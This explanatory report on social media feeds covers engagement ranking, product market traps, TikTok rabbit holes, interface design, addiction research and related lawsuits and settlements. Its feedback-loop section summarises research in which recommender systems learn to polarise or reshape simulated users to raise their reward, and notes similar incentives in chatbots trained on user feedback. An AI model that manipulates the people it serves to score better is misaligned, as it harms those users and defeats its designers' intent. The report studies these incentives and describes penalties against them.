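The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility, and more happiness, than Twitter's ranking.

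The new feed was less hostile because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. A feed built this way could be more pleasant but more one-sided. However, there were only twenty tweets to choose from, and few of them may have been civil tweets by opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

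Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people want than others. The study behind the "ragebait" dispute described earlier, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 715 American users of X about values such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, while the correlation for posts that X's ranking promoted was −0.15.

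Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). This part of the study covers only 961 actions by 149 people, and very few of the actions were replies. If the result for replies holds up, it complicates the view of Moehring and colleagues that a long comment is a clearer sign of what a person wants than a like, because people also write at length to those they think are wrong.

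*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) offers a reason why the errors would lean towards anger and envy instead of cancelling out. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so software trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. Lerman calls the resulting gap between predictable behaviour and human goals "functional misalignment". She argues that feedback loops widen it and that, across millions of users, it produces polarisation and poor mental health. The paper draws on existing studies and adds no new data. Its claim about mental health is the least secure, since Lerman notes that researchers still dispute whether social media causes such harm.

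### Using an app because everyone else does

In the two-selves model, the user decides alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied what happens when people use an app because others do. In the summer of 2023, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The researchers would hold some students to their answers, so real money was at stake.

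Researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. Users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. These amounts fell to $39 and $37 if the researchers were also offering to pay the other participating students at the same university to deactivate. Finally, the researchers asked about deactivating every participant's account at once, including the student's own. The average user would pay $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. In this sense, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app.

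Economists usually ask only the first question, which makes TikTok appear to be worth $55 to each user. That question compares having TikTok with being the only person without it, while the last question compares having it with nobody on campus having it. Adding the $55 to the $24 from the last question suggests that, for the average user, being left out is $79 worse than a campus without TikTok. The figure for Instagram is $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

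A student can be in this trap without any lapse of self-control. She may decide after careful thought to open Instagram every day and still wish that it did not exist, so her visits don't even show that she is better off than if there were no Instagram. The team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that the most common reason for staying on an unwanted platform was fear of missing out, which 76% gave as their main reason for using Instagram and 40% for using TikTok.

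The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone use. Students valued the apps less when everyone would lose them, but the average value stayed well above zero.

The exact sizes of these estimates are less certain. Only 57% of people who began the TikTok survey and 46% who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students may be more afraid of missing out than older adults. A plain survey question also gave different results from the one that used prices. 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% put a negative value on it. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, while 46% put a negative value on it.

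The students put a price on whole apps, so ranking by engagement may play no part in the trap. An Instagram that showed posts in chronological order could create the same trap if every classmate used it. A company can also gain users without improving its product, by making it more unpleasant to go without it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones, so that everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't own an iPhone.

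## How recommendations change the behaviour they learn from

In the two-selves model, a user's tastes are fixed, and the question is how well a company can infer them. On a real service, recommendations also affect the behaviour from which the company infers those tastes. A recommendation model picks videos, and the service records which ones the user watches. Engineers retrain the model on those records, and it then picks the next videos. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

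### Learning, narrowing and shifting

A feedback loop can turn a mild preference into an almost uniform feed. Suppose a woman watches bicycle videos for 30 seconds on average and all other videos for 20 seconds. At each update, the software gives bicycle videos a share of her feed equal to their share of her viewing time since the last update. If they start at 5% of the feed, they make up 7% after one update, 29% after five, 75% after ten and 96% after fifteen. Her tastes have not changed, but each update multiplies the ratio of bicycle videos to other videos by 1.5.

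In this example, the software has correctly learned that she prefers bicycle videos. But it has narrowed her feed far more than her preference justifies, since she would still watch a cooking clip for two-thirds as long as a bicycle video. A preference shift would be a further change, in which the recommendations alter what she wants. If she had once watched cooking clips for 20 seconds, but watched them for only 10 after months of bicycle videos, the feed might have changed her taste.

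All these cases look much the same in the company's records, because each produces a growing share of time spent on bicycle videos. To tell a preference shift from a narrowed feed, researchers could randomly give some users a narrow feed and others a mixed one for several months, then show everybody the same mixture. If the two groups watched different things from that mixture, the narrow feed had changed what people wanted, not only what they saw.

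A loop can also hide a taste that already exists. If the woman skips her first two cooking clips because she has just eaten, the software may stop showing them. It then collects no more evidence about whether she likes cooking clips, so it can't correct its mistake. Engineers deal with this through exploration, which means occasionally showing items with low predicted scores to find out how people respond.

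### Why a long horizon can reward changing the user

X's formula does not count whether a post makes the user more likely to watch the next one. If engineers instead train a system to maximise total viewing over a month, the system can score higher by changing the user's tastes.

Suppose a viewer wants cycling videos on some evenings and cooking videos on others. The software can't tell which, so she watches 60% of the videos it picks. If it showed her ten videos about a feud between racing cyclists, she would watch only three, but she would become absorbed in the feud and easier to predict, and would then watch 80% of its picks. Over 100 videos, she would watch 60 without the feud and 75 with it (3 of the first 10, then 80% of the other 90). Software that chose each video only by how likely she was to watch it would never show her the feud, because she would watch just 30% of those videos.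 Software that maximised total viewing would do better by showing her the feud if it planned over more than 25 videos. It could therefore make her more predictable without anyone at the company intending it.

Evans and Kasirzadeh tested this idea with simulated users in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first released in 2021. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of steps. Here, the software earned a reward when users engaged with the political content it recommended. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, then show them content that suited their new views. They call this user tampering. They also used causal diagrams to examine published designs for reinforcement-learning recommenders, and concluded that these designs did not adequately prevent it.

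The researchers designed the simulated users so that they could be polarised. The result shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and exploit this susceptibility where it exists, but not how easily a feed can change real people's opinions.

Training a model only on immediate rewards may not remove the incentive to change users' behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma between a learner and its future self. One action gives a higher reward now but lowers the reward in the next round. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should always take that action. The researchers then added an outer process that repeatedly compared several learners and copied the more successful ones. Some learners then gave up immediate reward to improve their later rounds, because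 the outer process favoured learners that did well over time.

Their outer process resembles how companies choose between versions of a feed. X's model may predict only immediate actions, but engineers set the weights on those actions after tests that last for weeks. If one version makes its users easier to please by the third week, it will look better in the test, and the company may keep it without learning why it did better.

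Krueger and colleagues propose repeatedly moving the learners between environments so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. On a social network, that would mean reassigning users to different versions every day or so. This conflicts with the year-long holdouts described earlier, which work only if people stay in the same group. Krueger and colleagues also tried their outer process on a simulated content recommender, and the recommender improved its performance partly by changing the population of users it served.

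Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring preference shifts before a company releases a system, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first train a model on past records to predict how users' preferences develop under different recommendations. They then use this model to forecast what a new recommender would do to people. Finally, they define a range of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would happen without the system's interference, and penalise the recommender for leaving that range. In simplified form:

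objective = predicted engagement − λ × distance from the safe shifts

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the cycling example, the feud gains 15 extra views per 100 videos, so a penalty worth more than 15 views would outweigh that gain. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, which again used simulated users, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

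Applying the method to a real service would be harder. The company would have to infer preferences from choices, with the problems described in the previous section, and somebody would have to decide which changes count as safe. People's tastes also change through friends, school and age, and nobody can observe how a regular TikTok user would have developed without TikTok. Preventing all change would be a mistake too, since a good recommendation can introduce someone to a lasting interest. Similar incentives can arise in chatbots trained on users' feedback.

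### A campaign that told people to go to bed

A trial on one of China's largest short-video platforms gives unusually direct evidence that a brief change can have lasting effects on a real feed. A typical user sees about 400 videos a day on the platform and spends roughly 1.8 hours there. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded clips, most of them under thirty seconds, telling viewers as if speaking to a friend that it was late and time to sleep.

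From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The increase ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Total use was 2.18% higher, or a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app. Only 18.5% of the treatment group had a sleep clip in their feeds, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the averages include many people the campaign never reached. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among those who got a clip only because of the bonus.

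| Treatment group compared with control group | Total use | Late-night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.18% | +14.75% |
| Six weeks after the campaign | about +0.8% to +1.0% a week | between about +3.6% and +6.9% a week |
| Eighth week after the campaign | no detectable difference | +3.6% |

Luo and colleagues explain the result as "forced exploration". They argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to reveal that they liked it, so their ordinary behaviour did not give the software enough evidence to update its recommendations. The sleep clips produced new evidence, the software updated, and the users' later feeds suited them better.

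Changes in the feeds fit this account. The share of gaming videos rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%, and the share of videos about books fell slightly. Subjects that celebrity fans had often watched before the campaign gained the most share, and much of the change lasted through the following eight weeks. People who never opened the app at night showed no difference in use. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not touch, showed no difference either. It should have risen too if the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, although Luo and colleagues can't fully exclude that explanation.

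Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Users became more likely to watch the videos they were offered in almost every category, including those with little connection to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices within each category, but users could also have become more willing to watch videos in general. Luo and colleagues also expected the celebrity share of the feed to rise most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

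The experiment is better evidence of matching than of manipulation. People at the platform chose the clips and the bonus, and the software apparently adjusted to the response. It had no plan to keep people up later by showing them sleep reminders. However, the researchers inferred users' tastes from what they watched, without asking them what they wanted. The clips may have created some of the interest that the software then appeared to detect.

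Better matching can also leave a user worse off. In the two-selves model, sessions lengthen when videos become more valuable to the user or more moreish, meaning harder to stop watching. Someone who watches until 3 a.m. may be enjoying a better feed or losing sleep she will miss in the morning. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep, mood or satisfaction, so their result doesn't show whether users were better or worse off.

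### Rabbit holes on TikTok

A rabbit hole is a long run of similar recommendations that grows as the user responds to them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes this pattern in TikTok's main feed. The Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It said TikTok had neither properly assessed the risk of rabbit holes nor done enough to reduce it. It was most concerned about repeated videos on sadness, isolation and body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

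*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes how investigators built the case. They obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and examined some 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, and argued that one such video may be harmless but hundreds in a row are not. Officials separated the case from complaints about endless scrolling and notifications, some of which the Commission had raised in February in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

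The Commission kept its testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. This is a sensible precaution for a regulator, but it means outsiders can't check how often or how quickly the tests produced a rabbit hole.

TikTok's main defence against rabbit holes is "dispersion", software meant to break up runs of similar videos. In the bicycle example, a cap of 20% on any one subject would stop the growth at the fourth update. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok does not say in its 2025 risk report how much repetition it allows. In the report, TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Those removals are poor evidence of whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits.

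The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. Martin reports its view that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission's explanation is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something. It wants TikTok to:

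- rely more on preferences that users state explicitly
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make the controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly.

If the software ignored viewing time, it would no longer treat staring at a distressing video as a sign of interest. Some feedback loops would remain, though, because it could still show more sad videos to a user who clicks "like" on them.

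TikTok rejects the findings. Bot Mutiny quotes a spokesperson who called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said the company gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's annual worldwide turnover.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, says the findings closely match two Amnesty International studies, which found that children who engaged with videos about mental health could end up with feeds of depressive and suicidal content. Such studies are good evidence of what TikTok can show people, but they don't establish that the feed made anyone want sad videos.

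A rabbit hole can be harmful even if the user's preferences don't change. If an unhappy teenager watches sad videos for 50% longer than other videos, the arithmetic in the bicycle example could fill his feed with them while his taste stays the same.

### TikTok's holdout group

TikTok ran a randomised test of a feature meant to break up harmful runs of videos. Bloomberg revealed the test in August 2026, citing a confidential company document from March 2023. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok withheld the feature from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. According to the document, the company was balancing safety against its ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

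TikTok's software randomly assigned the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, to the holdout group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* (2026) reports on TikTok's review of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. The company found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break its rules, and that almost 10% broke them.

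These figures show how concentrated a feed could become without the feature, but they can't show that the feed caused his death, because nobody can know what would have happened to him in the other group. With random selection across 15 million people, however, the company could have compared the two groups to measure whether the feature reduced repeated exposure, how it affected use, and whether it changed how often people searched for help. In a US Senate letter (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for the full results, including how well the feature worked.

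The case complicates the argument for long holdouts, because testing a protection for a year also denies it to the holdout group for a year. TikTok's internal review recommended cutting the holdout to under 1% of users and the test to seven days. A smaller group would expose fewer people and could still be large enough to measure many outcomes, but a seven-day test would miss most effects that build up through a feedback loop. A company could also exclude minors from such a test, and a former member of TikTok's safety staff told Bloomberg that TikTok should have done so. TikTok described the test as routine and said it had since refined its methods.

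A lawsuit in New York alleges that TikTok ran "ghost" and "placebo" tests on thousands of children and teenagers who tried to turn on a safety feature, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026). TikTok disputes the allegations, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). If the allegations are true, some users who believed they had changed their feeds were still getting the old recommendations. Their behaviour afterwards would be poor evidence of whether they had accepted those recommendations willingly.

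### YouTube experiments that found little change

Experiments on political videos have found much smaller effects than the term "rabbit hole" suggests. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They randomly assigned participants to politically balanced or slanted recommendations, then measured their views on policy. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little detectable effect on those views.

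This is stronger evidence about persuasion than any of the simulations, because the participants were real people who chose what to watch. It counts against the claim that a few slanted recommendations quickly turn ordinary viewers into partisans. But the researchers manipulated only about 15 recommendations per participant, or just over 130,000 in total, while the Chinese platform serves a typical user 400 videos in a day. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effects of months of exposure, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

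In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) studied YouTube's recommendations using automated accounts (bots) that imitate viewers. The bots first copied the viewing histories of real users. Some then kept copying those users, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan content on average than those that kept copying users, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while those on the home page changed more slowly.

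On YouTube, partisan viewing seemed to come mainly from what users chose, and a user who changed her habits could get away from partisan recommendations fairly quickly. The finding may not carry over to TikTok, where the next video starts without the user choosing it from a list. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, before the study, to recommend fewer borderline videos. Because the study used bots, which have no tastes for a feed to change, it measured only what the software offers.

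Neither study tested the exposure that worries the Commission. Even if an adult's opinion on a policy is hard to change in one sitting, thousands of videos over several weeks may affect a teenager's mood or body image differently.

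## Interface features that prolong use

A ranking system picks the next video, and the interface determines what happens if the user does nothing. Designers can lengthen sessions by removing points where people tend to stop, and prompt new ones by adding cues to return.

Small changes at a stopping point can prolong viewing. Suppose a viewer has a 40% chance of stopping at the end of each 40-minute episode, so she watches 2.5 episodes on average (1 ÷ 0.4). If autoplay lowers that chance to 35%, she watches 2.86 on average, or about 14 minutes more, even though the episodes are no better.

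### Infinite scroll and autoplay

Infinite scroll loads new posts before users reach the bottom of the page, so they never come to a last post or a "next page" link. Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, compared it with a feed in which people had to react to each post before seeing more. People remembered the posts better with the second design, but most found it frustrating. The study had only 30 participants, and better memory doesn't show that they would have scrolled for less time at home.

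Baughan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested stopping points in *"I Don't Even Remember What I Read"* by giving 43 Americans a modified Twitter app with features such as short custom lists, labels marking where the user had already read, and time-limit messages. These features reduced the absorbed state in which people scroll without noticing what they are doing. Some participants said losing themselves in the feed could be a pleasant break, so a stopping point may also interrupt something the user wants.

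Autoplay removes the decision to start the next video. The best-known test is *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025), which covered 76 American subscribers. Those who switched autoplay off watched roughly 20 minutes less a day, in shorter sessions. Netflix's catalogue and recommendations stayed the same, so this is a cleaner test of an interface than the Reels trial described earlier. But with so few people, only a large difference could reach statistical significance, and the true effect may well be smaller. Participants disagreed about whether the convenience of autoplay was worth its drawbacks.

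### Notifications, streaks and like counts

A notification prompts people to start a session. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people in India to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out.

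Notifications may account for less use than people commonly assume. In *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021) used wearable cameras to film 37 people's daily phone use. Notifications prompted only 11% of the interactions, and people started the other 89% themselves. The sample was small, and the study doesn't show how much of this checking was a habit formed by earlier notifications. In Facebook's year-long test, described earlier, users who got far fewer notifications eventually visited more often than the others.

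A delay before an app opens can interrupt a visit that no notification prompted. In *Directing Smartphone Use Through the Self-Nudge App one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied an app that makes people wait briefly before opening a chosen app and then asks whether they still want to. Over six weeks, 280 users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open the chosen apps. They had installed one sec to cut their use, so other people might back out less often.

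A streak counts consecutive days of activity, and a user who misses a day loses the count. On Snapchat, two friends who message each other daily build up a shared count, and both lose it if either misses a day. The clearest field evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 2016, GitHub removed streak counts from users' profiles without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2021) found that long streaks then became rarer. Weekend activity fell, as did the number of days on which people made exactly one contribution. The fall in single-contribution days suggests some programmers had been doing the minimum to keep their streaks going.

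Streaks can also discourage use once they are broken. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) reports experiments in which people were more likely to continue an activity when a log highlighted their unbroken streak, but less likely to continue when it highlighted a broken one. This gives companies a reason to sell or give away streak repairs.

Visible like counts reward the person who posted and show everyone else what is popular. Instagram began hiding the counts from some users in 2019. In 2021 its head, Adam Mosseri, said this had less effect than the company had expected on how people felt and how much they used the app, and Instagram made hiding the counts optional.

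### Learning from likes

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation of why likes might affect behaviour in *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement*. Animals that press a lever for food press faster when food comes more often, because each idle minute then costs them more. The researchers proposed that people space their posts in the same way. In the simplest version of the theory, a person chooses the gap τ between posts to minimise:

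cost = C ÷ τ + R × τ

The best gap between posts is τ = √(C ÷ R), where C represents the effort of posting, which is greater when posts are hurried, and R is the average rate at which likes have been arriving. If likes arrive four times as fast, the best gap is half as long.

This explanation fitted the timing of more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. Because popular people may post more anyway, the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 participants posted memes on a simulated network. The participants posted more often when the researchers gave them more likes.

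The experiment is good evidence that likes encourage posting. It is less relevant to the woman watching bicycle videos, who posts nothing and gets no likes. It also doesn't test the popular comparison with slot machines, because that comparison depends on rewards being unpredictable and this model uses their average rate. Learning from rewards doesn't imply harm either, since people learn to return to a good restaurant in the same way.

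Rewards matter less once a behaviour has become a habit, a response that a familiar cue triggers without much thought. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, found that social motives had little influence on people who already posted habitually. If so, hiding like counts would do more to prevent new habits than to break old ones.

### Habit and self-control

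Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured habit and self-control separately in *Digital Addiction*, a randomised trial with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They recorded participants' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up about 153 minutes a day at the start.

To test for habit, researchers paid some participants to cut down their app use for three weeks. Participants earned $50 for each hour they took off their average daily use, or about $2.50 per hour avoided. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If past use had no influence on current use, the gap should have closed as soon as the payments stopped.

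Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, as a test for self-control problems. They could loosen a limit, but only from the next day. People who were already using their phones as they wished would have no reason to set limits, yet more than three-quarters of the group set limits that had some effect. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks without any payment.

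The effects of the two treatments can be compared in dollars per hour. If a price of $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes, a price of about $1 an hour would cut it by 22 minutes. Roughly speaking, these people behaved as if the apps were worth $1 an hour more to them in the moment than when they planned ahead.

The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day. This is higher than the 16% figure for two main reasons. First, use is habit-forming, so the effects of a lasting reduction in temptation would build up over time. Second, people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Participants repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, and people who underestimate their temptation will set their limits too loosely.

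The 16% was measured directly in the experiment, but the 31% is an estimate that depends on the model being right about habit and awareness. The participants were volunteers, and the trial took place during the first months of the pandemic. Even so, it shows that many users are divided in the way the two-selves model describes. But the limits applied to whole apps, so the trial doesn't show how many of the 48 minutes are due to autoplay or infinite scroll.

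### The word "addiction"

Economists often call a product addictive if using it today makes people want more of it tomorrow. The apps in the trial meet that definition, but so might ordinary habits such as jogging. Clinicians use stricter criteria, such as withdrawal, repeated failure to stop and serious damage to other parts of a person's life. The World Health Organization's list of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but no social media disorder.

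*Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (Anderson and Wood, 2025) compares how many people think they are addicted with how many have symptoms of addiction. In a representative sample of 380 American adults who used Instagram, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% reported enough symptoms to be at risk. The researchers argue that most of the others who felt addicted have a habit. In an experiment, users who were prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control and blamed themselves more for overuse, so the label may make the problem harder to solve.

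The problem could still be serious despite the low figure. Two per cent of 100 million users is 2 million people, and the sample included no teenagers, who are the focus of most of the lawsuits. A person can also lose half an hour a day to poor self-control without any clinical symptoms, so Allcott and colleagues' result is compatible with Anderson and Wood's. Mild lapses seem to be common and clinical addiction rare.

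### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to avoid "systemic risks", including harm to minors, mental health and sleep, as IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* explains. So regulators don't have to show that anybody is clinically addicted. The Act does not ban addictive design as such, but a planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, may deal with it more directly.

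On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach because of its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said the company had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's theory that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode".

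TikTok already offered screen-time tools, but the Commission considered them too easy to dismiss. TikTok's own data support that view. NPR reported in 2024, citing documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky, that a prompt after 60 minutes had reduced teenagers' use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission instead suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender system.

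A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". The company can contest them, and earlier cases have taken a year or more. Isola reports that the Commission later added preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on rabbit holes in November.

### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Section 230, a US federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs sue over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay instead of over posts.

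The first such case to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that on 25 March 2026 the jury decided Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing.

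Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. One claim in the case was that the companies had failed to warn the plaintiff of the risks.

Meta and Google denied wrongdoing and pointed to their safety tools and parental controls. According to Ranked Brief (2026), Meta's lawyers attributed the plaintiff's poor mental health to other causes and a spokesperson pointed to abuse in her childhood, while YouTube's lawyer told jurors that her medical records contained no mention of addiction to YouTube. Google's spokesperson called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site" (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

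In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

News reports often pair this verdict with one from New Mexico a day earlier, which concerned different conduct. The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from sexual predators. In a second phase, a judge found in August that Meta had created a public nuisance. The judge ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to adopt safety measures, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026).

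### Can a court separate design from speech?

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected an appeal by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, which had claimed immunity under Section 230. The ruling allowed thousands of lawsuits to go ahead (CBS News, *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*). In April, Massachusetts' highest court had ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design their own products (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*, 2026).

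Mike Masnick, a critic of Meta, argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that courts can't separate design from speech. He asks readers to imagine Instagram with all its present features but only videos of paint drying. In his view, nobody would get hooked, so any harm must come from the content. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who regards the way a service presents posts as an editorial decision. Every website has to put its posts in some order, and Masnick fears that small forums could not afford to defend their choices in court.

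The paint example shows that autoplay needs appealing videos to work, but it doesn't show that autoplay has no effect. In the Netflix trial, people watched less without autoplay even though the shows stayed the same. The objection is stronger against lawsuits over ranking than against rules on night-time notifications. Choosing which posts to show is close to what a newspaper editor does, whereas the notification rules apply regardless of a message's content.

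### Meta's settlement with the states

Attorneys general from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), Washington, D.C., and several territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and will pay up to $17.1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that only $12 billion is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments.

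The main changes apply to users under 18:

| Feature | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Add pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total |
| Autoplay | Prompt teenagers with a choice to turn it off |
| Notifications | Block them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Like counts | Hide them by default |
| Personalised feed | Offer a feed that is not personalised |
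| Total use | Stop access after two hours a day, and from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limit |

If rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). California's summary describes a ban on showing like counts to anyone under 18, while Massachusetts's mentions only those on teenagers' own posts. According to the privacy group EPIC, parents can also set the non-personalised feed as the default or turn autoplay off by default.

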